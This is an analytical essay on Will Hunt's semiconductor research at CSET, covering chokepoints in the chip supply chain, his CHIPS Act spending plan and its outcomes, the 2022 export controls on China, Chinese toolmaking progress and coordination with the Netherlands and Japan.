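# Will Hunt's semiconductor research, export controls and AI compute governance

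## Will Hunt's research and the chip supply chain

Will Hunt is a technology policy researcher who studied how the world makes computer chips and which countries could keep others from making them. From 2020 to 2022 he published as a research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He wrote about chip factories, known as fabs, the machines they use and the engineers who run them. His papers came out shortly before two large American interventions in the industry. In August 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which paid companies to build fabs in the United States. That October, the government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them through export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence.

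Advanced chips also provide the computing power, or compute, behind artificial intelligence, so the same supply chain interests people who want governments to influence how AI develops. Hunt argued mainly for keeping China dependent on foreign suppliers and making American supply secure. Arguments for using the supply chain to govern AI came mostly from other writers.

Before joining CSET, Hunt did policy research at the University of Oxford and at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. CSET's biography describes him as a doctoral student in political science at Berkeley. On 20 July 2021 he testified before a subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee. He later took leave from CSET to serve as special advisor for policy in the Commerce Department's CHIPS Office. Mike Schmidt, the office's former director, recalls in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS Everything Bagel Work* that its first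 employee started in September 2022, so Hunt cannot have joined before then. The office awarded subsidies, while another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles export licences, so Hunt's time in government is not evidence that he shaped the controls on China. The publications CSET lists under his name date from 2020 to 2022.

### From design to finished chip

In *Testimony before the Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research (STAR) Subcommittee*, Hunt (2021) divided chip production into three stages. A company designs the circuit, a fab builds it on a silicon wafer, and a packaging plant assembles and tests the finished chips. Some firms, such as Intel, have traditionally designed and made their own chips. "Fabless" firms such as Nvidia only design chips and leave fabrication to foundries, which make chips for other companies. The largest foundry is TSMC,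 the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.

The stages of chip production require semiconductor manufacturing equipment (chipmaking tools), materials, design software and licensed pieces of circuit design. The most expensive and complex tools are for lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the most advanced kind, and immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the previous generation.

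In Hunt's account, no country is strong in every part of the chip supply chain. The United States dominates research and is strong in design, design software and most chipmaking tools, but weak in lithography and advanced foundries. The Netherlands and Japan lead in lithography. Taiwan and South Korea lead in advanced fabrication, and Taiwan also dominates packaging. Japan and several European countries supply materials and other tools. China's strengths in 2021 were in the least sophisticated work, such as packaging, packaging tools and raw materials. It had many low-end fabs and was improving in design, but it relied on the United States and its allies for most of what goes into an advanced fab.

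Hunt wanted export controls to target chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that their governments can deny it to others, with no substitute soon available. A large market share alone is not enough. In 2021 China made about a third of the world's discretes (simple components such as single transistors), more than any other country, but this gives Beijing little leverage because the parts are easy to produce and Japan and Europe also make them. EUV machines are a chokepoint because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Governments sometimes use chokepoints even against friendly countries. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of specialised chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute, then approved some licences, and the tension eased.

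### The argument from chips to AI

From these facts one can build an argument about AI in five steps. It is a reconstruction from several people's work, and Hunt never set it out whole:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, needs many advanced chips.
2. Making those chips takes tools from a few firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.
3. China cannot soon replace those tools with its own.
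4. The governments concerned will act together.
5. They can therefore influence who builds frontier AI.

Hunt argued explicitly for the second step, telling the subcommittee that without certain inputs China "will be unable to manufacture leading-edge chips" (those made with the most advanced process in commercial use). He examined the third in a 2021 report on China's toolmakers. On the fourth, he recommended that the United States and its allies control EUV and immersion DUV tools, certain materials and fab software, and normally refuse licences for them, but he made no forecast. His 2022 paper on toolmakers moving production abroad examines one way such a policy could fail.

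He wrote little about the first step, though he counted AI among the sensitive uses of advanced chips. Apart from a short proposal for security features on AI chips, he did not work on the fifth. A CSET primer listed among his works comes closest to it. The primer includes a warning that unrestricted access to advanced chips could let China pursue AI computing that threatens the United States and its allies. That warning is about rivalry between states and does not address how to govern AI in general.

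### A plan for $37 billion

The United States depends on foreign chipmakers too. Its share of world fabrication capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Early in 2021 Congress authorised subsidies for new fabs without providing the money. A Senate bill then proposed $39 billion for manufacturing, with $2 billion reserved for older kinds of chip. In *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hunt (2022) worked out how to spend the remaining $37 billion.

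Hunt cited an industry estimate that even $50 billion would raise the American share of world chipmaking capacity by only one or two percentage points. Spreading the money evenly would therefore have achieved little, so he ranked types of chip by how much sensitive users such as data centres and the military need them, how concentrated their production is in places at risk, and whether buyers could switch to another source.

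Hunt put leading-edge logic chips first. Logic chips process data rather than storing it as memory chips do, and in 2021 the newest generation in production was called "5 nanometre" (smaller numbers mark newer processes). Hunt estimated that Taiwan had roughly 85% of the world's 5-nanometre capacity, South Korea had the rest and the United States had none. The figure for Taiwan looks too high. His appendix lists 360,000 of about 539,000 wafers a month there, which is 67%. *After the CHIPS Act* (Kannan and Feldgoise, 2022), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, also gives 67%, with 31% in South Korea. The American figure is still zero, although Hunt noted that it would be much higher if Intel's best process, about one generation behind, were counted. Intel used that capacity only for its own chips, so fabless American firms had to go to TSMC or Samsung, and the Energy Department's supercomputers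 ran partly on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

Hunt worried most about a war over Taiwan. He thought China was unlikely to invade for the fabs, since fighting could damage them and the United States and its allies could cut off the tools and materials they need. But an invasion for other reasons would probably end trade with both Taiwan and China. Earthquakes and drought were also risks. A 1999 earthquake shut Taiwan's main chipmaking district for six days, and memory prices tripled.

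Hunt based the $23 billion for leading-edge logic on projected American demand. He estimated world demand for leading-edge foundry capacity at 250,000 wafers a month in 2021, growing 5% a year, and attributed a quarter of it to the United States. That made 69,000 wafers a month in 2023 and 76,000 in 2025. One fab makes about 35,000 a month, so each new generation would need two fabs. At roughly $5 billion of subsidy per fab for the 3-nanometre generation and $6 billion for 2-nanometre, the totals were $10 billion and $13 billion. The four fabs would cover American demand until about 2027.

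Hunt divided the fabs by company because a chip designed for one firm's process cannot simply move to another's. He estimated from sales of phones, tablets, computers, consoles and servers that TSMC made 55% of the leading-edge chips that Americans used, Intel 25% and Samsung 20%. He therefore allotted two fabs to TSMC and one each to Intel and Samsung. He calculated that if Intel had two and TSMC one, the United States would still rely on Taiwan for half of its TSMC chips.

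DRAM, the working memory of computers, came second. South Korea had half of the world's capacity, and most of the rest was in Taiwan and China. A DRAM plant is economical only at about 100,000 wafers a month, so Hunt proposed one large fab for $5–10 billion, perhaps for Micron, the only big American producer. It would have about 6% of world capacity, enough to supply the most sensitive users. The last $4–9 billion would pay for two to five fabs making older logic chips of the kind used in cars and weapons. He also wanted Germany, Japan and South Korea to invest in these fabs.

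Hunt thought that waiting would be costly. He expected the subsidy needed to attract one leading-edge fab to exceed $10 billion within ten years.

### The engineers

Hunt thought the US chip industry needed skilled workers as well as money. *The Chipmakers* (2020), which he wrote with his CSET colleague Remco Zwetsloot, found that about 40% of high-skilled semiconductor workers in the United States were born abroad. The number of American students in relevant graduate programmes had stayed near 90,000 since 1990, while the number of international students had grown from 50,000 to 140,000. More than 80% of the international PhD graduates stayed in the country. Much of what chip engineers know is tacit, learned on the job from experienced colleagues rather than from manuals. Engineers take this knowledge with them when they leave, and some who trained in the United States had gone home to found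 and staff TSMC. Hunt and Zwetsloot accepted that China might gain from returning engineers, but they found no evidence of a significant outflow and warned against screening so strict that it would drive talent away.

In *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent*, Hunt (2022) estimated that the eight fabs in his building plan would employ about 27,000 people, with 3,000 at each of seven logic fabs and 6,000 at the memory fab. He multiplied the expected growth in each occupation by its existing share of non-citizens to estimate that the fabs would need about 3,500 foreign workers. He considered this an underestimate, because new fabs need unusually many experienced engineers at once. He proposed a capped visa for Taiwanese and South Korean chip workers, along with long-term spending on American students. In his earlier testimony, he had suggested a cap of perhaps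 1,000 visas a year.

The worry proved justified in July 2023, when TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked workers who could install the equipment. Local building unions resisted its plan to bring people from Taiwan until the two sides reached an agreement that December. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) used CSET's labour estimates to call on Congress to create a "Chipmaker's Visa". In September 2026, Karsten and Koslosky (2026) still recommended wider immigration routes in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*.

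### What the government bought

Congress provided the $39 billion in August 2022. By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 projects. The Congressional Research Service reports a breakdown by chip type that is close to Hunt's.

| Type of chip | Hunt's plan (share of $37 billion) | Awards by January 2025 (share of $30.7 billion) |
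|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | at least $23 billion (62%) | about 59% |
| Leading-edge memory | $5–10 billion (14–27%) | about 20% |
| Older chips | $4–9 billion (11–24%) | 10%, including current-generation chips |

CSET's *Recommendations to the U.S. Department of Commerce* proposed the same order of priorities in March 2022, and Hunt later worked in the office. The resemblance still does not prove influence, because anyone who studied the industry's geography could have arrived at the same priorities.

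The match is poorer by company. Intel won the largest grant, about $7.9 billion. TSMC received $11.6 billion, but about $5 billion of that was loans, and Samsung received about $4.7 billion. In August 2025 the government turned Intel's money into a 9.9% stake in the company and released it from the construction milestones in its contract. Intel has delayed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 and has said it might cancel the project if it doesn't find customers. Micron has delayed its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030.

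TSMC has gone far beyond the two fabs in Hunt's plan. Its first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips at a profit. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that the second would start receiving tools in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. The company broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026. TSMC's Arizona output for Apple alone is 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). Hunt had put American demand for TSMC's leading-edge chips at 146 million a year in 2021.

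But leading-edge chips have become more advanced. Hunt's schedule had American fabs making 3-nanometre chips in 2023 and 2-nanometre chips in 2025. TSMC plans volume production of 3-nanometre chips in Arizona for the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Hunt's calculation also assumed that demand would grow 5% a year and counted mostly phones and computers, whereas world chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher by value than a year before. Part of that rise came from higher prices, so it is a poor measure of growth in demand for wafers. Still, four fabs seem unlikely to meet American demand in 2027.

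### Objections to reshoring

TSMC might have built its American fabs without federal money. It announced its move to Arizona in 2020, before Congress had provided any. It raised its American commitment from $65 billion to $165 billion in 2025, and then to $265 billion in July 2026, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026). President Trump credits the 2025 increase to his threat of tariffs. In a report that Tufts University reproduces, TSMC declined to say whether tariffs were the reason. One of its executives attributed the faster schedule for the second fab to demand from AI customers.

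The subsidies probably did bring the first fabs forward. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that chip companies began hiring in June 2021, as soon as the Senate passed its subsidy bill. Hunt also thought that TSMC's early construction probably depended on informal promises of federal money. The subsidies explain much less of the later expansion. Hunt had allowed for this, writing that if companies would build without help, the government should save the money for later generations of chips.

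Others doubted that subsidies could be enough. ITIF's *Incentives Essential to Ensuring America Possesses a Leading Semiconductor Industry* (2022) was a reply to the argument, made in a newspaper column, that the United States could not match China's spending and that China would waste much of its money. Hunt's plan aimed at a fixed amount of capacity, so it did not depend on matching another country's spending. A harder problem is that the capacity becomes outdated. Kannan and Feldgoise warned that Congress would probably have to pay again to stay at the leading edge, and that allies might bid against each other for the same fabs. Hunt conceded both points. He estimated that the generation due in 2028 would cost more than $21 billion, and he wanted talks with Taiwan and South Korea on limiting subsidies. Fiscal 2026 was the last year of CHIPS Act funding, and the 35% tax credit for new fabs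 covers only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) also notes that chipmakers learn by doing and so build new fabs next to old ones, which favours Taiwan. TSMC's growing campus in Phoenix suggests that a new cluster can form once the first fab works. Packaging has lagged behind, with only 3% of the incentives going to specialist packaging firms, according to *Innovation Lightbulb* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS also expects American designers to depend on East Asian manufacturers for the foreseeable future.

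A fab in Arizona still leaves the United States dependent on foreign toolmakers, because it needs Dutch lithography machines as much as a fab in Taiwan does. CSIS (2025) names the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as places that still control key chokepoints. An American fab can count on buying from them, while a Chinese fab that wants the same machines needs the consent of governments that may refuse it.

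## Can China be kept dependent on foreign chipmaking tools?

Hunt and his colleagues Saif Khan and Dahlia Peterson assessed China's chances of building its own chipmaking tools in *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a March 2021 CSET report. They found that Chinese firms had serious weaknesses in almost every kind of tool, above all in lithography, metrology (measuring the structures on a wafer) and inspection (looking for defects). The leading foreign toolmakers had intellectual property and engineering teams that a newcomer would struggle to match.

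Hunt, Khan and Peterson still thought that a country with China's money and political will could catch up. How soon would depend on five "accelerants" that would help it develop its own tools: imported components, government subsidies, explicit knowledge that firms can copy from machines and documents, tacit know-how, and collaboration between Chinese toolmakers and fabs. They recommended export controls on advanced tools, on key components and on technical data. They also wanted allied governments to screen Chinese investment in toolmakers and to fund research and training at home.

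Two months earlier, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) had explained the purpose of keeping China dependent. If China could not make advanced chips, it would have to import them, and the exporting governments could refuse chips meant for weapons or surveillance. Khan therefore proposed the controls on tools, materials and fab software that Hunt also recommended. The materials he named were photomasks and photoresists (the stencils and light-sensitive coatings used in lithography). He wanted China to remain able to buy chips for peaceful commercial uses, and he advised against any country imposing controls alone where buyers could find another supplier.

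### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) restricted chips, tools, components and people's work in a single rule, which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. The bureau cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance as its reasons.

The limit on AI chips had two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reached it with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that fast connections matter when a data centre links many chips to train a large model, so powerful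 chips for games consoles stayed legal. The second threshold was easy to design around. Nvidia and others went on selling China slightly weaker chips that the Bureau itself considered nearly as good for training AI, and in October 2023 the government widened the controls to many more chips and tools, according to CSIS.

The rule required a licence to export eleven kinds of deposition tool, which lay thin films of material on a wafer, to any buyer in China. It also required a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, even an ordinary spare part, if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese fab that made advanced chips. "Advanced" meant logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below (or with non-planar transistors), DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND, the memory used for long-term storage, with 128 layers or more. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence, but it promised to consider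 fabs in China individually if their owners were based in the United States or certain partner countries.

Another clause covered items for building chipmaking tools in China. It applied to older types of tool as well as advanced ones, including lithography machines that print features smaller than 2,500 nanometres.

The rule also required "US persons" to get a licence to ship, service or help to supply items for advanced Chinese fabs, even when the items lay outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer could no longer repair a Japanese machine at such a fab without a licence. The term "US persons" includes green card holders as well as citizens, as Ambrose (2022) pointed out in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*.

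The last part was the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip above both thresholds and orders it from TSMC. According to CSIS, every advanced fab in the world depends on American tools, including TSMC's in Taiwan. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to send the chip to China, even though the chip never enters the United States. CNAS (2022) notes that even partial use of American equipment is enough for the rule to apply. A fab that ignored the rule would risk losing its own supply of tools. For 28 Chinese organisations, including several supercomputing centres, the Bureau applied a similar rule to a much wider range of foreign-made goods.

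This gives Washington some control over advanced chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers. It has less control over SMIC, China's most advanced logic foundry, which already owns many foreign machines. The United States can withhold parts and service for those machines but cannot take them back.

### How closely the rule followed the recommendations

The rule and the CSET reports overlap considerably. Both cover advanced tools and their components, with licences normally refused. Khan's list of options included controlling chips made abroad with controlled equipment, which is how the foreign direct product rule works. Hunt, Khan and Peterson had also asked for restraint with "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, because they feared that heavy use of these controls would drive foreign engineers away. The Bureau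 exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirements for listed chips and tools.

But Khan had wanted to deny China the tools and sell it most of the chips. The rule also denied it the best AI chips, even for commercial use, which reduced the dependence he hoped to exploit. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to fund a Chinese rival. CSIS answered this objection in 2022 by arguing that the other controls would stop the rival from designing and making competitive chips. By that argument, the long-term success of the chip ban depends on the tool controls.

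The rule was also unilateral. The Bureau said it would replace it with multilateral controls if an international export control group adopted them. The new list of tools contained no lithography machines, although Hunt and Khan had put these first. American firms lead in deposition but not in lithography, so Washington needed Dutch and Japanese help to block immersion DUV machines.

Khan later took a post at the White House, and Ambrose describes the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as an architect of the controls. CSET's ideas plausibly reached the people who wrote the rule, but this doesn't show that its reports caused the rule. The government also did the opposite of what Khan had advised on commercial chips and unilateral action.

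### The accelerants since 2021

Hunt, Khan and Peterson feared that importing a few components would save Chinese toolmakers years of work, namely the light sources, laser amplifiers and optics in EUV machines and the light sources in immersion DUV machines. The rule went further, restricting almost any American item meant for toolmaking in China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* argues that the controls still leave gaps for subcomponents. Meanwhile, Chinese firms are replacing foreign parts. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, claims that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for wafer fabrication are now domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The remaining parts may well be the hardest to make.

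Export controls cannot stop a government from subsidising its own companies. Hunt and his co-authors suggested challenging illegal subsidies at the World Trade Organization, or offering to relax controls if China cut them. China has instead spent more. According to Khan, only 8% of an early $12.7 billion in chip subsidies went to tools and materials. The third round of the state's main chip fund is expected to invest over $47 billion across the industry, and Chinese analysts expect tools, particularly for lithography, to remain a priority. But more money may not speed up progress much. In 2021, Hunt, Khan and Peterson thought the funding already exceeded what the young toolmaking industry could use efficiently.

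Explicit knowledge comes from taking machines apart and from stealing designs. The paper's priority was to withhold tools that China had not yet acquired. The most important of these was EUV, and Washington had already persuaded the Dutch government to stop a sale to SMIC in 2019. Chinese fabs already had immersion DUV machines. China now builds its own immersion machines, while one analyst puts its EUV technology roughly where ASML's was in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. This difference is weak evidence that having a machine to copy helps, since EUV is also much harder. Controls on shipments do little to prevent theft. In 2023 a Dutch newspaper reported that a former ASML employee who had stolen trade secrets was working for Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

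On tacit know-how, the authors counted about 1,100 Chinese nationals at toolmakers outside China. Few went home, but those who did often got senior jobs. The rule's restrictions on US persons covered a different group, Americans and green card holders who helped Chinese fabs, and that group may have mattered more. Industry sources told Gregory Allen, for CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, that before October 2022 foreign toolmakers trained their Chinese customers, helped them plan fabs and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for them. Such help was still legal for older kinds of chip in late 2024. Allen also heard that Chinese customers had begun to demand that suppliers remove American citizens from their supply chains.

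### Chinese fabs and Chinese toolmakers

The controls may have sped up the development of Chinese tools by encouraging fabs to work with Chinese toolmakers. A new tool needs years of testing in a working fab before it processes wafers quickly and with few defects. In 2021 Chinese toolmakers struggled to find fabs willing to help. A fab that can buy a proven American machine has little reason to risk its output on an unproven Chinese one. Once Washington refuses to license the American machine, the fab has far more reason to take that risk.

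The 2021 recommendations had the same problem. Withholding advanced tools makes them harder to copy, but it also gives Chinese fabs a reason to work with Chinese toolmakers. Their main safeguard against this was funding research to keep American and allied firms ahead. Even if that kept Chinese tools inferior, Chinese fabs could still use them.

In July 2025 CSET published market shares that show where Chinese toolmakers had advanced.

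| Type of tool | China's gain, 2019–2024 (percentage points) | China's share in 2024 | Largest supplier in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | almost none | about 4% at most | Netherlands, 79% |
| Wafer polishing | 8 | about 11% (2023) | United States, 60% |
| Dry etching (engraving patterns) | 9 | 11% | United States, 59% |
| Dry stripping (removing used photoresist) | 17 | 35% | China and Japan, 35% each |
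| Deposition | 6 | 7% | United States, 61% |
| Advanced packaging | 4 | 7% | United States, 65% |
| Testing simple chips | 24 | 69% | China, 69% |

China gained most where the technical barriers were lowest. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips, it gained no share and held less than 1% of worldwide sales. CSET's six areas of Chinese progress also exclude lithography, metrology and inspection, the main weaknesses in 2021. Sales figures lag behind technical progress, though, and leave out tools that a company builds only for itself, as Huawei may be doing.

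CSET concluded that the controls had almost certainly raised demand for Chinese tools. China's share of the market for wafer polishing tools jumped from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it due to one company, Hwatsing. Four leading Chinese chipmakers use Hwatsing's tools, and the company says this has helped its research. The timing suggests that the October 2022 rule contributed, although Chinese fabs were buying large quantities of all kinds of tools at the time.

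But the shift had begun by 2019, when the memory maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then. According to Allen, it was reacting to the United States' decision in 2018 to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. Fear of controls was enough to start the collaboration, and the 2022 rule probably strengthened it.

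Chinese tools were still a small part of what Chinese fabs bought. Allen calculated that they made up 9.6% of purchases in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%. Almost all of these tools were for making older kinds of chips.

### Chinese lithography in 2026

By July 2026 the state-backed Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered its first five and that tests for 28-nanometre production were under way in a fab. The first customers were to be SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that ASML's shares fell more than 7% in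 a day on the news, and that only a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s.

Five machines are too few to count as commercial scale, so they do not refute that forecast, but they suggest that China may move faster than it predicted. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a move towards limited commercial use. Immersion machines can print 7-nanometre chips if a fab exposes the same layer several times, but each exposure must line up almost perfectly with the last, so the machine must be far more precise than one used for 28-nanometre chips. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine that can print 7-nanometre chips this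 way. The Chinese government's 2015 plan called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

For now China can make AI chips without building its own machines, because it already has several hundred DUV machines. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect these to print millions of high-end logic dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI chips. China's makers of advanced chips have not had to slow or halt production at their existing fabs, though CSIS thought they might when the rule came out and called it a devastating blow to them. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* still judges that the controls have set Chinese AI chipmaking back significantly. A fab without EUV can make advanced chips, but it needs more steps for each one and usually wastes more of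 them.

China is therefore still dependent on foreign lithography, but this gives foreign governments less leverage than Hunt's argument suggests. A lithography machine works for many years after its sale, so refusing to sell new ones limits growth in China's chip output more than it limits current output. But a fab uses up materials and has to keep buying them. According to James, Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines need. Chinese-built machines need it as much as Dutch ones. Khan's proposal to control photoresists has had less attention than lithography controls, but it might take effect faster.

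### Did the controls speed China up?

Two CSIS studies disagree about whether the export controls have backfired. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that the controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools. Chinese fabs have turned to domestic and other foreign suppliers, and American toolmakers have lost revenue that would have paid for research. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with an interest in fewer restrictions, funded the study, though that does not make its argument wrong.

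Allen, whose study had funding from the RAND Corporation, replies that China set out to replace foreign tools long before the controls. It called for self-sufficiency in chips in 2006 and set targets for particular tools in 2015. Naura, one of its largest toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Research spending by the eight biggest listed toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that the early controls made China want its own tools more without stopping foreigners from helping to build them, while those of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help. He admits that fabs stockpiling foreign tools, and so buying fewer Chinese ones, could also explain the data.

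He also points out that China has advanced fastest where the United States imposed no controls, as in solar cells and electric cars. This argument is weaker because Allen himself attributes the difference between solar cells and chips to how much harder chipmaking tools are to build. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of controls, though it does show that China can take over an industry without controls provoking it.

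The evidence supports Allen's view that China would have tried to replace foreign tools even without the controls. It also supports the view of Reinsch and his colleagues that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers they had struggled to find. Those customers helped most with simpler tools, which Chinese firms could already nearly make. Whether they will also help with lithography depends on how China's first immersion machines perform in its fabs.

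The two studies agree more about what to do next. Reinsch and his colleagues want fewer unilateral controls and new incentives for allies to join multilateral ones. Allen thinks no American concession would persuade China to give up its goal, and that the United States should aim to make China's effort as expensive and complicated as possible. He too considers it important that Dutch and Japanese companies do not sell China what American companies cannot.

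## Acting alone or with the Netherlands and Japan

A Chinese fab that cannot buy an American tool may be able to buy a Dutch or Japanese one. The US government can respond in three ways. To see how they differ, suppose ASML builds an immersion DUV machine in the Netherlands with some American parts, and a Chinese fab orders it.

A unilateral control restricts only American exports. Washington can stop American companies from selling the fab their deposition tools, but the Dutch company ASML can still ship its machine to China. With an extraterritorial control, Washington claims authority over ASML's machine because it contains American parts, and ASML needs an American licence to ship it. With a multilateral control, the Dutch government refuses permission under its own law, by agreement with the United States and Japan. Japan also stops Nikon, the only other foreign company that makes these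 machines, from selling one to the fab.

### Why Hunt wanted agreement

Hunt preferred multilateral controls. He gave his reasons in *Preserving the Chokepoints* (2022), a CSET paper he wrote with Andre Barbe, a World Bank consultant, before the October 2022 rule. They asked whether American toolmakers were moving production abroad and whether export controls would speed up the move. If production left, the United States would lose leverage over China and depend more on other countries for tools.

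The companies' annual reports seemed to show a large shift of production abroad. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of floor space outside the United States rose from 13% to 40% at Applied Materials and from zero to 67% at KLA, another of the three big American toolmakers. Applied Materials said that about half of its production took place in Singapore, and Lam Research, the third, had built its largest plant in Malaysia. But floor space is a rough measure of production. The companies did not say every year what each building was for, so some of the figures may include buildings that were not used for manufacturing.

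Trade figures showed much less change. The United Nations attributes a tool to the country where it is made, regardless of who owns the factory. By that count, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands still accounted for most of the world's tool exports in 2020, with the United States and Japan tied for first. Singapore's exports had grown, but only in line with the whole market. Barbe and Hunt noted that these figures exclude tools sold to domestic chipmakers, and so understate American and Japanese production. They also warned that a new factory abroad might take years to affect the figures.

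The companies gave ordinary reasons for going abroad, such as buying foreign firms, hiring engineers and being near customers in East Asia. None said it had moved to escape export controls, though Barbe and Hunt doubted a company would admit it. Controls had also been light until then. In 2018 toolmakers filed only seven applications for licences to sell to China, and the government approved them all. But the three largest American toolmakers had told investors that they could, if necessary, supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from factories outside the United States.

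The case against unilateral controls rests mostly on those remarks. An ordinary American export control usually does not cover a tool that an American company builds in Singapore, so the company can keep selling the tool by moving production there. The foreign direct product rule does cover such tools, and Barbe and Hunt accepted that it works in the short run. But they argued that over time it gives companies a reason to design products without American technology. An agreement among the main toolmaking countries avoids both problems, because a company gains little by moving from one of them to another.

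The existing forum for such agreements was the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Barbe and Hunt thought it was too large for this purpose. Russia is a member, and adding a new control was slow and sometimes impossible. They wanted a smaller group including Japan and the Netherlands, and they welcomed talks that had already begun.

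A small group would stop ASML and Nikon from replacing American sales, but its controls would not cover Lam's plant in Malaysia, which is outside both the group and Wassenaar. To close this gap, either Malaysia would have to join or the United States would need extraterritorial controls on American companies' foreign factories. The October 2022 rule partly filled the gap through its restrictions on US persons.

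### What the allies agreed to

The United States issued the October 2022 rule without waiting for a new group, then asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow. In January 2023, officials from the three governments reached an understanding, which they never published, and the two allies wrote their own rules.

| In force | Government | Tools that came to need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types, for lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection |
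| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's newer immersion DUV machines (NXT:2000i and later) and some deposition tools |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection tools |

EUV machines already needed a Dutch licence, and ASML has never delivered one to China.

American pressure probably played a part in the allies' decisions to extend their controls. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over the two older immersion models when they were going to advanced Chinese fabs, however little American content they had. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both. When the United States extended its control over foreign-made tools again that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had rules of their own.

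Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules name China, and they require licences rather than ban exports. The Dutch government can still allow older immersion machines to go to Chinese fabs that make less advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* describes continuing arguments over whether ASML may sell its less advanced machines in China and service those already there. The Netherlands took part in Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, from December 2025, at first without signing. It was therefore willing to join a small group of the kind Hunt wanted while still disagreeing about what to deny China.

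In his 2021 testimony, Hunt asked the United States and its allies to presumptively deny export licenses for immersion DUV machines as well as EUV machines. The allies have done so only for EUV. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. In April 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the secretary of state that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that he wanted the administration to curb such sales.

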